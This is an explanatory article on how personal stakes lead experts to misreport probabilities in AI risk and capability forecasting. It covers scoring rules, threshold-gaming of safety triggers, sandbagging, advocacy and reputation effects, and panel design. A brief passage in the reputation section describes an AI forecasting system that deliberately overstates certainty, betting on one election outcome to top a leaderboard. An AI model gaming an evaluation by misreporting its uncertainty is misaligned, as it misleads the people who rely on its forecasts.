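# Incentive effects on expert probability elicitation for AI forecasting

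## What expert elicitation is and where incentives enter

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting estimates of probabilities or quantities from people with relevant knowledge. Analysts have long used it in fields where data are scarce, such as nuclear safety, and researchers now use it to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach particular abilities and how much harm it could do. These estimates inform companies' safety decisions and public debates over regulation. Experts often know this when they answer, which gives some of them a reason to report a number they don't believe.

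For a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked 16 of its staff a question very close to "Will this model be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months?" The evaluation group METR reports in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the survey opened by naming the safety ruling it would inform.

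Suppose an engineer privately puts the chance of a particular AI harm at 30%, then discusses it in three conversations without learning anything new between them. The first is with an academic who promises anonymity and plans to average her answer with several hundred others. She has little reason to misreport her estimate, but also little reason to think hard about it. When her employer asks, she says 15%, because a high number would oblige the company to add safeguards and delay a launch her team has worked on for a year. If she thought the company careless, she might say 60% instead. When a regulator asks, she could give a low number to keep new rules away from her industry, or a high one so that nobody can later accuse her of failing to warn.

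### Why AI forecasting relies on judgement

Actuaries can check a flood risk model against flood records, but AI risk modellers have no such record because the catastrophes they worry about have not happened. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts. Records of smaller incidents exist but are incomplete. For example, databases of software vulnerabilities typically leave out whether an AI system was involved.

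The systems also change quickly. An uplift study, which compares what people can do with and without an AI system's help, comes closer to measuring risk than most tests do. But it is expensive, and its findings apply to a model that developers may soon replace. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that are cheap to run on each new model.

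A benchmark score shows that a capability exists. Harm also depends on who gets hold of the system, what they try to do with it, and how well the target defends itself, so at present experts usually estimate the harm from the score. Murray and colleagues ask experts to suppose that a given task is the hardest coding task a model can solve more than nine times in ten, and then to estimate how likely it is that a cybercrime group with full access to the model could develop a certain kind of malware. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and revise them, and the researchers then combine the revised figures.

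Jackson and colleagues say this sort of elicitation partly compensates for the shortcomings of evaluations. An expert's stake in the answer can also easily influence it without anyone noticing, because the benchmark score leaves a wide range of answers defensible. An answer that an expert has shifted by ten points looks much like a sincere one.

Small panels make this worse, because in a panel of five, one person who moves an answer by 25 points moves the average by five. Few people understand both AI and, say, ransomware, so Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used human experts to estimate AI's contribution in only one of their risk models. For the others, they had language models play the experts. Demand for such numbers is growing. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk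 modelling without defining it.

Most AI elicitation happens in one of four settings:

- **Academic surveys** question many researchers at once, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) did in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, with 2,778 respondents.
- **Standing panels** return to their members with new questions in repeated waves; in one wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success.
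- **Risk models** break a harmful event into steps and ask experts for the probability of each.
- **Company capability rulings** use staff judgement to help decide whether a model has crossed a line in the company's own safety policy.

### Belief, report and stake

The engineer's belief is the probability she holds, 30%, and her report is the probability she states. Strategic responding means reporting a probability that differs from one's belief because of the effects the report will have. A stake is anything an expert gains or loses from the report, apart from payment for accuracy, such as the delayed launch, the new regulation, or a reputation for foresight or alarmism.

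Experts can have a good track record even when their stake in a decision influences their forecasts. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024), a game theory paper, studies how an expert who is affected by the decision-maker's choice can do best for herself while her forecasts still pass a calibration test. Forecasts are calibrated when, for example, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. An expert can meet this standard while withholding information. Suppose it rains on half of all days in a town, and a forecaster knows each evening whether it will rain the next day. If she announces a 50% chance every time, her record is perfectly calibrated, even though she never shares what she knows about the next day.

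Anonymity reduces some incentives to misreport a forecast but not others. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if current practice continues. Many panellists are also co-authors, and the paper acknowledges that some may hold positions in organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. It argues that anonymous collection and aggregate reporting limit the influence of those interests. That is right for personal credit and blame, since nobody can trace a figure to the person who gave it. But a panellist who wants stricter or looser rules cares about the published average, and anonymity does not reduce an answer's effect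 on it.

Resolving a forecasting question means settling it by a stated rule, so that the forecasts can be scored. The opening question would be hard to resolve. Someone would have to specify which tasks an entry-level researcher does and who judges whether the model does them well enough, and if the company never tries the replacement, there may be no outcome to check. Larger questions are even harder to resolve. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that no forecast of the arrival of human-level general AI has ever resolved, so nobody has a track record of making such forecasts.

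Honest answers are also weaker when there are no outcomes to score them against. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) makes the economic argument that careful thought takes effort, and respondents have no material reason to make the extra effort if nobody rewards it.

When a question does resolve, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. The most common one for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Write *p* for the belief and *r* for the report. The expert expects a loss of (1 − *r*)² with probability *p* and of *r*² with probability 1 − *p*, which gives

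*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The term *p*(1 − *p*) depends only on what she believes. All she controls is (*r* − *p*)², and that is smallest, at zero, when she reports her belief. With a belief of 30%:

| Report | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.25 |

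A scoring rule is proper if people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Suppose a study penalized people by the absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The engineer, who believes the probability is 30%, would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 30% but only 0.30 by reporting 0%, so she would do better by understating her probability.

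A proper scoring rule gives an expert the best expected score for reporting honestly, but it doesn't account for her other incentives. If the engineer believes the probability is 30% and reports 20%, her expected Brier score rises by only 0.01. In a study that docked $100 for each full point of Brier score, that would cost her $1 in expectation, much less than a year's work on a launch is worth to her.

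### Four sources of wrong answers

An expert's answer can be wrong because of honest ignorance, cognitive bias, motivational bias that she doesn't notice, or deliberate strategic responding. In the first three cases, she reports what she believes, but her belief is wrong. Her report differs from her belief only when she responds strategically.

People often mistake honest ignorance for something worse. The engineer can't know which tools her colleagues will build around the model over the next three months. If the model does replace a researcher in that time, her 30% wasn't necessarily a bad estimate, let alone a dishonest one, since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often.

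The standard treatment of the two kinds of bias is Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, a review from general risk analysis that does not deal with AI. They define a cognitive bias as a systematic gap between a person's answer and the answer given by a formal rule, such as the laws of probability. One example is anchoring, where people start from whatever number is in front of them and adjust too little. Another is overconfidence, where people give ranges that are too narrow.

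Cognitive bias alone can produce very large gaps between probability estimates. The 2024 preprint of the survey by Grace and colleagues cites a study in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question gave sample odds of other unlikely events. The graduates had no obvious stake in their answers, so a large gap between two groups of experts isn't enough to show that their motives differ.

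A judgement shows motivational bias when it is influenced by how much the person wants or fears an event, a consequence or a choice. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt include deliberate cases, such as a contractor who underestimates a project's cost to win the bid, which overlap with strategic responding. But they stress that the bias can also be unconscious. For example, people often underestimate how long a software project will take even when they have no reason to mislead anyone. They list five motivational biases, shown here with invented AI examples.

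| Bias | What happens | Evidence they cite | How it might look in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affect influenced | Feeling for or against an outcome colours the estimate | Perception of pandemics and human-caused hazards | Someone who loathes autonomous weapons overrates their failure rate |
| Confirmation | A wish to be right steers the search for evidence | Experiments, medical diagnosis, court reasoning | A sceptic of fast progress remembers mostly the failed demonstrations |
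| Desirability of a positive event | Wanting something makes it seem likelier | Games of chance, project costs and durations | A team expects its own model to be ready on time |
| Undesirability of a negative event | A wish to be cautious shifts estimates of harm | Life events, "conservative" risk assessments | An analyst rounds up every step of an attack |
| Desirability of options | Estimates lean towards a favoured choice | Anecdotes only | A supporter of a pause overrates the danger of going on |

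When a cautious analyst rounds probabilities up, the effect compounds across steps. If an attack needs five independent steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the attack has about a 3% chance of succeeding. Rounding each step up to 60% raises that to nearly 8%, about two and a half times as much, though no single estimate looks exaggerated.

The row on favoured options comes closest to the problem of experts who shade their answers to support a policy, and it has the thinnest evidence. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt could cite only anecdotal support, such as risk assessments by Defra, the British environment department. They consider every motivational bias hard to correct, whereas some cognitive biases go away once an analyst explains the logic. Their remedies for wishful thinking include scoring rules, hypothetical bets against the hoped-for result and a panel with opposing views.

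Advice for AI risk modellers has tended to focus on cognitive biases. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, recommend formal protocols, calibration training and diverse panels to guard against them. A diverse panel may also cancel out some opposing interests. Training is unlikely to help much when an engineer believes a probability is 30% and knows how to express it, but chooses not to report it because of her employer.

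It is very hard to tell from outside whether an error comes from an unnoticed motive or from plain misjudgement. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers worked 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. They may have liked the tools and wanted them to work, or people may just be poor at timing themselves. Either way, they seem to have meant what they said, so a rule that rewards sincere reports would not have corrected the error.

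In METR's survey of AI use (2026), METR's own staff reported a smaller gain in the value of their work from AI than any other subgroup did. METR suspects that they had the earlier findings on misjudged productivity in mind. Their lower answers would then reflect better information rather than bias, but an outsider could as easily suspect loyalty to their employer's best-known result, and the survey figures are consistent with both explanations.

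Expressive responding means using a survey answer to signal a preference or an allegiance instead of a belief. Political scientists worry about it when partisans give conflicting answers to simple factual questions. An AI researcher might put the chance of human extinction at 0% to show contempt for the whole discussion, or at 90% to show whose side she is on. Unlike a strategic respondent, she isn't trying to influence what happens, and she might well give the same answer if she expected nobody to use it. Hiding the purpose of a study therefore does little to prevent expressive responding, though it may reduce strategic responding considerably.

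Finally, a survey can be biased even when everyone who answers is sincere and well informed. Suppose that of 100 experts, half believe a disaster has a 10% chance and half believe 40%, so the true average is 25%. If 10 of the less worried experts and 30 of the more worried ones reply, the published average is 32.5%. The higher figure looks like exaggeration, but it is entirely due to the other 60 experts not replying. The bias can also run the other way. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Grace and colleagues tested their survey for participation bias, which requires some information about the people who didn't answer as well as those who did.

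## Working out how each use of an estimate pulls the answer

Anyone planning an elicitation can predict much of the strategic responding before the first expert answers by listing everyone who will use the estimate and writing down, for each use, who would gain from a higher number and who from a lower one. The planner should do this in advance, when the prediction can still turn out to be wrong, because afterwards people can find a motive behind any answer. For example, they can attribute a high risk estimate from safety researchers to a desire for funding, and a low one to a desire to look reasonable.

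Estimates about AI have five common uses. A manager may turn an estimate into a target for the person who gave it, and a researcher may use one as a benchmark to show that a result is surprising. An estimate can also trigger a safeguard, support one side of a policy debate, or build the forecaster's reputation.

### How far a stake moves an answer

Take the engineer who believes an event has a 30% chance. Suppose a study pays her *m*(1 − Brier score), so that a perfect forecast earns *m* dollars. Suppose she also gains *b* times her report *r*, for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Here *b* is what it would be worth to her to move the report all the way from 0% to 100%. With *p* for her belief, she expects to receive

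*m*[1 − (*r* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*)] + *br*.

As she raises *r*, the stake pays her at a rate of *b*, while her accuracy pay falls at a rate of 2*m*(*r* − *p*). She does best where the two rates are equal, which gives

*r* = *p* + *b*/(2*m*).

The shift doesn't depend on what she believes, unless it would take her report below 0% or above 100%. If she gains from a low number instead, *b* is negative and the report moves down. With *m* = $100:

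| Stake *b* | Best report | Accuracy pay she gives up | What the shift earns her |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 30% | $0 | $0 |
| $10 | 35% | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| $40 | 50% | $4 | $8 |
| $140 | 100% | $49 | $98 |

The first few points of exaggeration cost the expert almost nothing, so even a small stake moves the answer a little. Large stakes outweigh ordinary survey payments. If a high report could cost the engineer a $5,000 bonus, so that *b* = −$5,000, then *m* = $100 is too small to keep her from reporting 0%. To limit the shift to five points, *m* would have to be ten times the stake, or $50,000.

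A larger panel reduces her stake. If the company acts on the average of 400 answers, changing her answer by one point moves the average by only 1/400 of a point. Her stake falls to $12.50, and *m* = $125 is enough to keep her answer within five points of what she believes.

With *m* = 0, nothing in the model limits the shift, even when the stake is small or a large panel dilutes each expert's answer. Real experts don't all answer 0% or 100% in unpaid surveys, presumably because they dislike lying or fear looking absurd. Those feelings act like a hidden *m*, which a study's organisers can't easily measure.

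If every expert had the same known stake, an analyst could subtract the resulting shift from their estimates. In *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, a review of economic forecasting, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2012) similarly argue that an observer who knew the forecasters' incentives completely could work back to their honest estimates. In practice, experts' stakes differ in size and direction, and few experts disclose them.

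### Targets

A manager whose bosses will judge her against her own forecast has a reason to sandbag, or forecast low. Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, analysed sandbagging in Soviet factories, where managers tried to convince planners that output would be small to get an easy quota. Planners also based new quotas partly on recent output, so a factory that did conspicuously well could expect a harder quota next time. Unlike sandbagging, which distorts the forecast, this ratchet effect gives people a reason to hold back the work itself.

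Suppose an AI company asks its safety team how likely it is to have a monitoring tool ready by June. The team believes the chance is 80% but says 50%, which earns it more credit if the tool is ready and less blame if it isn't. If the tool is ready in April, the team may not say so until June, because finishing early would bring a tighter deadline for its next tool.

A Soviet reform that began in 1971 tried to remove the reason to sandbag by letting the factory choose its own target and paying more for ambitious ones. Planners first set a tentative target and a bonus for meeting it. The factory could then raise or lower the target, and its planned bonus rose or fell by a fixed amount β per unit. Once the results were in, the factory earned an amount α, smaller than β, for each unit above its chosen target and lost an amount γ, larger than β, for each unit below it.

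Here is the same scheme applied to a hypothetical team that runs safety tests on AI models. The tentative target is 80 tests, with a bonus of $8,000. Each test promised above the target adds β = $100, each test delivered beyond the promise adds α = $70, and each promised test the team doesn't deliver subtracts γ = $130. The team knows it can complete exactly 100 tests.

| Target the team chooses | Planned bonus | Adjustment at the end | Bonus paid |
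|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | $8,000 | +$1,400 | $9,400 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| 120 | $12,000 | −$2,600 | $9,400 |

Honesty pays best as long as α is less than β and β is less than γ. When the team is unsure how many tests it can finish, Weitzman shows that its best target is the one it expects to meet with probability

(γ − β)/(γ − α).

In the example, this probability is 30/60, or 50%, so the team reports its median estimate. If the penalty γ rises to $190, the probability becomes 90/120, or 75%, and the team chooses a more cautious target. The three amounts therefore determine which point in the team's probability distribution the target reveals. Soviet standards set α at least 30% below β and γ at least 30% above it.

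The scheme has limits. A team that dislikes financial risk will choose a lower target than the formula gives. The ratchet also remains, though Weitzman thought the reform weakened it by fixing targets and bonus rates for five years. His argument is theoretical, and he had only scattered reports of how the reform was working, some of them about factories that struggled to understand it. The scheme requires something countable, such as output or cost, which many AI questions lack.

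When an estimate helps win work, the incentive can reverse once the work is won. A contractor that quoted a low cost to win a bid has a reason to give a high one after getting the job if the contract makes it pay a share of any overrun but lets it keep only a smaller share of any saving. Similarly, an AI team may promise fast progress while requesting computing power, then predict much more modest progress after receiving it.

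### Benchmarks

Researchers sometimes collect forecasts before an experiment to show which results were surprising. A positive result looks more impressive if the forecast was low and obvious if it was high.

Suppose ten experts forecast how many novices will complete a laboratory task with an AI system's help, and their honest average is 30%. Three of them want the study to attract attention, so each lowers their forecast by 20 points, and the average falls to 24%. If 40% of the novices succeed, the result is 16 points above the average forecast instead of 10. This incentive can pull an expert's forecast in the opposite direction from their public views. An enthusiast for the technology gains from a low forecast, because it makes the system's success more striking, while a sceptic gains from a high one.

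The best-known study of such forecasts is *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016), from behavioural economics. DellaVigna and Pope measured how hard nearly 10,000 online workers tried at a simple task under 18 conditions, such as higher pay or comparison with other workers. They showed academic experts the results of three conditions and asked them to forecast the other 15. Of the 314 experts they contacted, 208 forecast all 15.

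The average forecast correlated well with the results (0.77). DellaVigna and Pope also asked the experts which kinds of forecaster would do best. The experts expected highly cited academics to be clearly more accurate, but if anything those academics were less accurate. Without those predictions, a reader could have dismissed the finding as something everyone already knew.

Some of the experts had written papers on the motivators tested in the experiment, so they had a reason to overrate them. But experts who had worked on a topic were not measurably more or less accurate than the others. This is only mild evidence against a large bias, because these experts may also have known more, which could have offset some wishful forecasting.

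The people who run a study also have a stake, because they choose which forecast to compare their result with. In DellaVigna and Pope's data, the typical expert's forecasts were off by about 8% of the average score, while the average of all the experts' forecasts was off by only 5% and beat 96% of individuals. An AI forecaster with an error of 6% would do better than the typical expert but worse than the average forecast, so its developer would prefer to report the comparison with the typical expert.

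The measure of accuracy matters as much as the baseline. The online workers predicted the size of the effects much less accurately than the academics did, but their average forecast put the conditions in almost exactly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.95 against 0.83 for the academics. A developer who picks the baseline and the measure after seeing the results can make a system look strong or weak without changing its forecasts.

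Human baselines for AI forecasters can also mislead when everyone is honest. Many test questions come from public prediction sites, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. A language model may have seen the human forecasts in training or may find them through a search. If it copies them, matching human accuracy shows little about its own ability. Researchers can avoid this by collecting the human forecasts privately, but then they need to give people a reason to try, because careless answers help someone promoting an AI system as much as deliberately bad ones do.

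### Triggers

A trigger produces a different pattern from a steady stake, because all that matters is which side of the line an answer falls on. Suppose a company adds safeguards if the engineer puts the chance of some dangerous capability at *t* or more, and she gains *B* from avoiding them. If her belief *p* is above *t*, she can report just under *t* instead. That costs her about *m*(*p* − *t*)² in accuracy pay, so it is worth doing whenever

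*p* − *t* < √(*B*/*m*).

With *t* = 50%, *B* = $4 and *m* = $100, the right-hand side is 0.2, so she will shade any belief between 50% and 70%.

| Belief | Cost of reporting just under 50% | Gain | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | None needed | None | 45% |
| 55% | $0.25 | $4 | Just under 50% |
| 65% | $2.25 | $4 | Just under 50% |
| 75% | $6.25 | $4 | 75% |

Someone who is very worried may therefore answer honestly while a moderately worried colleague does not. Suppose the company asks 100 engineers who have these incentives and whose beliefs are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and each thinks her own answer could decide the matter. The 20 with beliefs between 50% and 70% all report about 49%. The average falls by only about two points, but the share who put the chance at 50% or more drops from half to 30%. A company that counts answers above a threshold is therefore much more exposed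 to this underreporting than one that takes an average, unless the average is near the threshold.

An engineer who wants the safeguards has the opposite incentive. With the same numbers, she would report 50% for any belief between 30% and 50%, and she can report a higher belief honestly. If *m* = 0, either engineer will answer on their preferred side of the line, however far their belief is from it. A cluster of answers on one side of the line and a gap on the other is a sign of strategic responding, though a preference for round numbers can also produce a cluster at 50%.

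A forecast can trigger a safeguard that has to be in place before a model exists. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical AI developer, has a risk tier for models with a 50% chance of solving hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. One version requires strong protection against theft before the company develops such a model. Since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, someone has to predict whether the next one will reach the tier. A prediction of "probably not" saves the company a lot of money and trouble.

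Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must sort models into risk tiers and describe the safeguards each tier would need. They must also estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier their models have already reached, and give their reasons and assumptions. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or work with other companies. The EU's AI Office gets an unredacted copy of the document containing the estimate within five business days of the document's confirmation.

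This use mostly pulls forecasts towards later dates. The safeguards are due only when a model reaches the tier, so an early forecast does not formally trigger them. But it gives the AI Office a reason to ask whether they will be ready, and a late forecast delays that question. A company that forecasts 2029 and reaches the tier in 2027 may look careless, which limits how late a date it will want to give. But it can mostly avoid looking careless by giving a wide range, such as one to five years away, and the Code treats information about future developments as subject to change. The measure does not reward accuracy, so *m* is close to zero apart from the company's reputation with the regulator.

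Investors give developers the opposite incentive, since they like to hear that a powerful model is coming soon. If a developer gives the AI Office a later date than it gives its shareholders for the same capability, it has probably skewed at least one of the dates to suit its audience.

A company can also avoid giving a number. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI companies may be reluctant to measure how far AI is automating their own research, or to share the results, because of competition and fear of regulators. They recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. Independent forecasters have no employer with a stake in the estimate, but they usually know much less about the next model than its developers do.

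### Advocacy

An expert who wants a policy has a reason to move a risk estimate towards the figure that best supports it. If 70 of 100 experts want stricter rules and add ten points to their estimates, while the other 30 want looser rules and subtract ten, the average rises by four points. With equal numbers on each side, the shifts would cancel out in the average, but the experts would seem to disagree much more than they do.

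The direction in which an expert is tempted to shift an estimate depends on the decision it will inform as well as on the expert's opinions. A high estimate of the chance of very capable AI within three years might persuade one government to restrict its companies and another to subsidise them. An expert who wants restrictions has an incentive to overstate that chance to the first government and understate it to the second. A planner who knows only that a respondent "favours regulation" can't predict which way the answer will lean.

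The best evidence that outside rewards distort forecasts comes from finance. Marinovic and colleagues review research on security analysts, who forecast the performance of companies that their employers often want as clients. Analysts tend to be too optimistic, and those with a record of optimism have had more successful careers, even after researchers control for accuracy. Competition seems to reduce the bias, which tended to grow when brokerage houses merged and fewer analysts competed.

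The evidence from other forecasters is more mixed. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, discuss an earlier study by the economist Takatoshi Ito, who found that exchange rate forecasts leaned towards whatever would benefit the forecaster's employer. Ito called these "wishful expectations" and left open whether the forecasters were deceiving others or only themselves. In the working-paper version of their study, Laster and colleagues found no such bias in American growth forecasts, where the type of employer explained less than 1% of the variation in whether forecasts were above or below the consensus.

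One proposed reason for the difference is that an exporter gains from a weak currency and an importer from a strong one, whereas banks and manufacturers both gain from economic growth. AI surveys that compare "industry" with "academia" also compare groups with overlapping interests, since some academics advise AI companies, and some company staff work on safety and would welcome a delay. A planner would learn more from grouping experts by what they gain from a high answer than from grouping them by employer.

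In some surveys, people who work on AI safety have given higher estimates of the probability of catastrophe than superforecasters, who are selected for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Critics say that safety researchers' jobs and standing depend on the danger being high. Defenders reply that anyone who wants money or fame has far better options, and that people with these skills would easily find other work if the danger vanished. That makes the argument about jobs weak, but the argument about standing is harder to dismiss, because a researcher famous for warning of the danger would find it painful to announce that they were mistaken.

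The same reasoning applies to AI companies, which gain when the public and regulators think their products are safe, and whose staff may hold shares. Both accusations explain very little without separate evidence that the experts' stakes changed their answers. People can cite motives to explain a high estimate or a low one, and can do so just as easily for climate scientists or nuclear engineers.

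Selection can produce the same gap even when everyone answers honestly and nobody changes their mind. Suppose 1,000 graduates could go into AI safety, of whom 800 put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and 200 put it at 20%. If 100 of the more worried group and 20 of the less worried group enter the field, the average estimate is 17% inside the field and about 4% outside it.

Selection also affects the comparison group. A superforecaster who becomes convinced that AI is very dangerous may leave general forecasting to work on the problem, while less worried superforecasters stay. People who think a company's product could kill them are also less likely to apply for a job there.

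Both explanations are probably partly right. The finance research makes it hard to believe that careers never influence estimates, but selection alone could produce a large gap, so the gap is poor evidence of bad faith. Tracking the same people as they change jobs would be more informative, because if selection explains the gap, their estimates should stay the same when their stakes change.

### Reputation

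Forecasters who want to look well informed have a reason to stay close to the consensus. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) set out the theory in *The strategy of professional forecasting*. Suppose published forecasts for some AI milestone centre on 2044, while a researcher's private evidence alone points to 2036. She trusts the two equally, so her honest estimate is 2040.

If she says 2040, readers who take her to be honest can work out that her private evidence pointed to 2036. But she expects the milestone in 2040, so she expects that evidence to look four years too early. She would seem better informed if readers thought her evidence had pointed to 2040, and she can make them think so by announcing 2042.

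Readers who understand this incentive stop taking the number literally. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, forecasts then become vague instead of shaded. The researcher can credibly say that she expects the milestone earlier than most people do, but not how much earlier.

The pull is weaker when there is less of a consensus to follow. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested a version of the theory in the laboratory and found that people concerned for their reputation told the truth more often when the outcome was more uncertain. AI questions are uncertain, but widely reported survey medians can still give a cautious expert a safe answer to stay close to.

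Other forecasters gain by standing out, because the press celebrates whoever came closest. Laster and colleagues describe how *Business Week* ran a photograph and profile of the economist with the best forecast of the previous year, while newspapers seldom named the economist with the worst.

Their model shows how much competition for publicity can spread forecasts apart. Suppose 100 forecasters all agree that growth has a 60% chance of being 2%, a 20% chance of being 1% and a 20% chance of being 3%, and that those who forecast correctly share the publicity equally. If everyone forecasts 2%, each has a 60% chance of getting one hundredth of the publicity. A forecaster who switches to 3% has a 20% chance of getting all of it. People keep switching until 60 forecast 2%, 20 forecast 1% and 20 forecast 3%, when nobody can gain by switching again. A reader would then think the forecasters disagreed,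 even though they all hold the same beliefs about growth.

Laster and colleagues tested the model on 20 years of growth forecasts from a business newsletter, sorted by the type of firm that made them. Independent forecasters, who depend on publicity, differed from the consensus by 0.82 percentage points on average. Economists at industrial corporations, which mainly use forecasts for their own planning, differed by 0.37 points. The independent forecasters also made the largest errors.

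Marinovic and colleagues found a similar tendency in *Business Week* forecasts from 1972 to 2004. They estimate that forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27, about twice the 0.13 it deserved. This is consistent with forecasters competing for attention, but the researchers acknowledge that overconfident forecasters, who sincerely overrate their own information, would produce the same numbers.

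Whether forecasters herd or stand out seems to depend partly on career stage. Studies have found more herding among less experienced financial analysts, and one study found that older and more established economic forecasters made more extreme and less accurate forecasts. Someone planning an AI survey might expect junior researchers to stay close to the published median and well-known researchers to stray from it.

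Long-range AI forecasts may reward boldness even more than economic ones do, because they take longer to check. Laster and colleagues also mention a "Rolodex hypothesis", which holds that journalists call people with extreme views whether or not they turn out to be correct. An economist who forecasts a recession every year is eventually right or visibly wrong, but a researcher who predicts human-level AI by a date decades away can get this attention for most of a career before the date arrives.

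Developers of AI forecasting systems can face the same temptation. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a system that has to forecast American politics in 2025 as of 2023, when either candidate is equally likely to win the presidential election. The system can bet on one winner and make all its other forecasts fit that result. Half the time it will do badly, but the other half it will probably beat every system that honestly reported its uncertainty. If only the top place on a leaderboard brings customers, the gamble is worth taking. Prize contests create the same problem for human forecasters.

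Anonymity should weaken both pulls, but Marinovic and colleagues report that forecasters often submit to anonymous surveys the same figures they have already prepared for publication. An AI expert who has given a number in a podcast may well repeat it in a confidential survey.

### When an estimate has several uses

Most AI estimates have more than one use, and the pulls from different uses can add up or cancel. In the model with *m* = $100, an engineer who gains $10 from a high report and $40 from a low one has a net stake of −$30, so she reports 15 points below her belief. Cancellation is a poor safeguard because a change in any one stake shifts the report. If the company drops the $10 incentive, her report falls by another five points even though her belief about the risk hasn't changed.

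The table gives a starting point for the planner's list. Every visible sign in it also has innocent explanations, which the planner should write down alongside the prediction.

| Use | Who has the stake | Expected direction | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The team whose later work others will judge | Low for its own performance, high for cost and time; the reverse while it is competing for approval | Results that beat the forecast again and again, but only slightly |
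| Benchmark | People who want a result to look surprising or obvious, including whoever chooses the comparison | Low to make a success surprising, high to make it look obvious | Supporters of a study forecast lower than critics; the baseline changes after the results arrive |
| Trigger | Those who would bear the delay or cost, and those who want the safeguard | Just under the line for the first, on or just over it for the second; later dates for the next risk tier | A pile of answers on one side of the line and a gap on the other; a regulator hears later dates than investors do |
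| Advocacy | Anyone who wants a particular policy | Towards the figure that supports it | Answers follow policy views more closely than knowledge of the subject |
| Reputation | Forecasters whose names appear beside their numbers | Towards the consensus to look well informed, away from it to attract attention | Answers bunch around the last published median, or the most publicity-dependent forecasters are the outliers |

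## Choosing experts, wording questions and combining answers

A planner who knows in which direction each stake biases experts' answers can reduce that bias without paying anyone for accuracy. The planner can do this by choosing carefully whom to invite, what to tell them, how to word the questions and how to combine the answers.

### Whom to ask

Insiders know more about an unreleased AI model than independent forecasters do, but they also have more at stake in the forecast. One compromise is to have insiders supply the evidence and generalist forecasters estimate the probability. Good forecasters are used to thinking in percentages, but they depend on what the insiders show them. An engineer could still bias the estimate by leaving out an awkward test result.

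SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has used generalists to support experts rather than replace them. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which cybersecurity experts estimated how much a language model would help a crime group create malware. They started from a 25% chance of success without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated for another study. In a larger study later that year, superforecasters ran the experts' discussion.

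Outsiders can also criticize an estimate instead of supplying one. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) argue that developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems, and recommend bringing in external challengers to find flaws in the safety argument. Challengers also have a stake in the result, because finding nothing looks like failure. They are therefore better as critics than as a source of the final estimate.

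Language models are the cheapest substitute for human experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports SaferAI's larger study, in which simulated experts gave probabilities within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. A language model has no financial stake in its answers, but the company that trained it has an interest in AI policy, and most of its training text comes from people with interests of their own.

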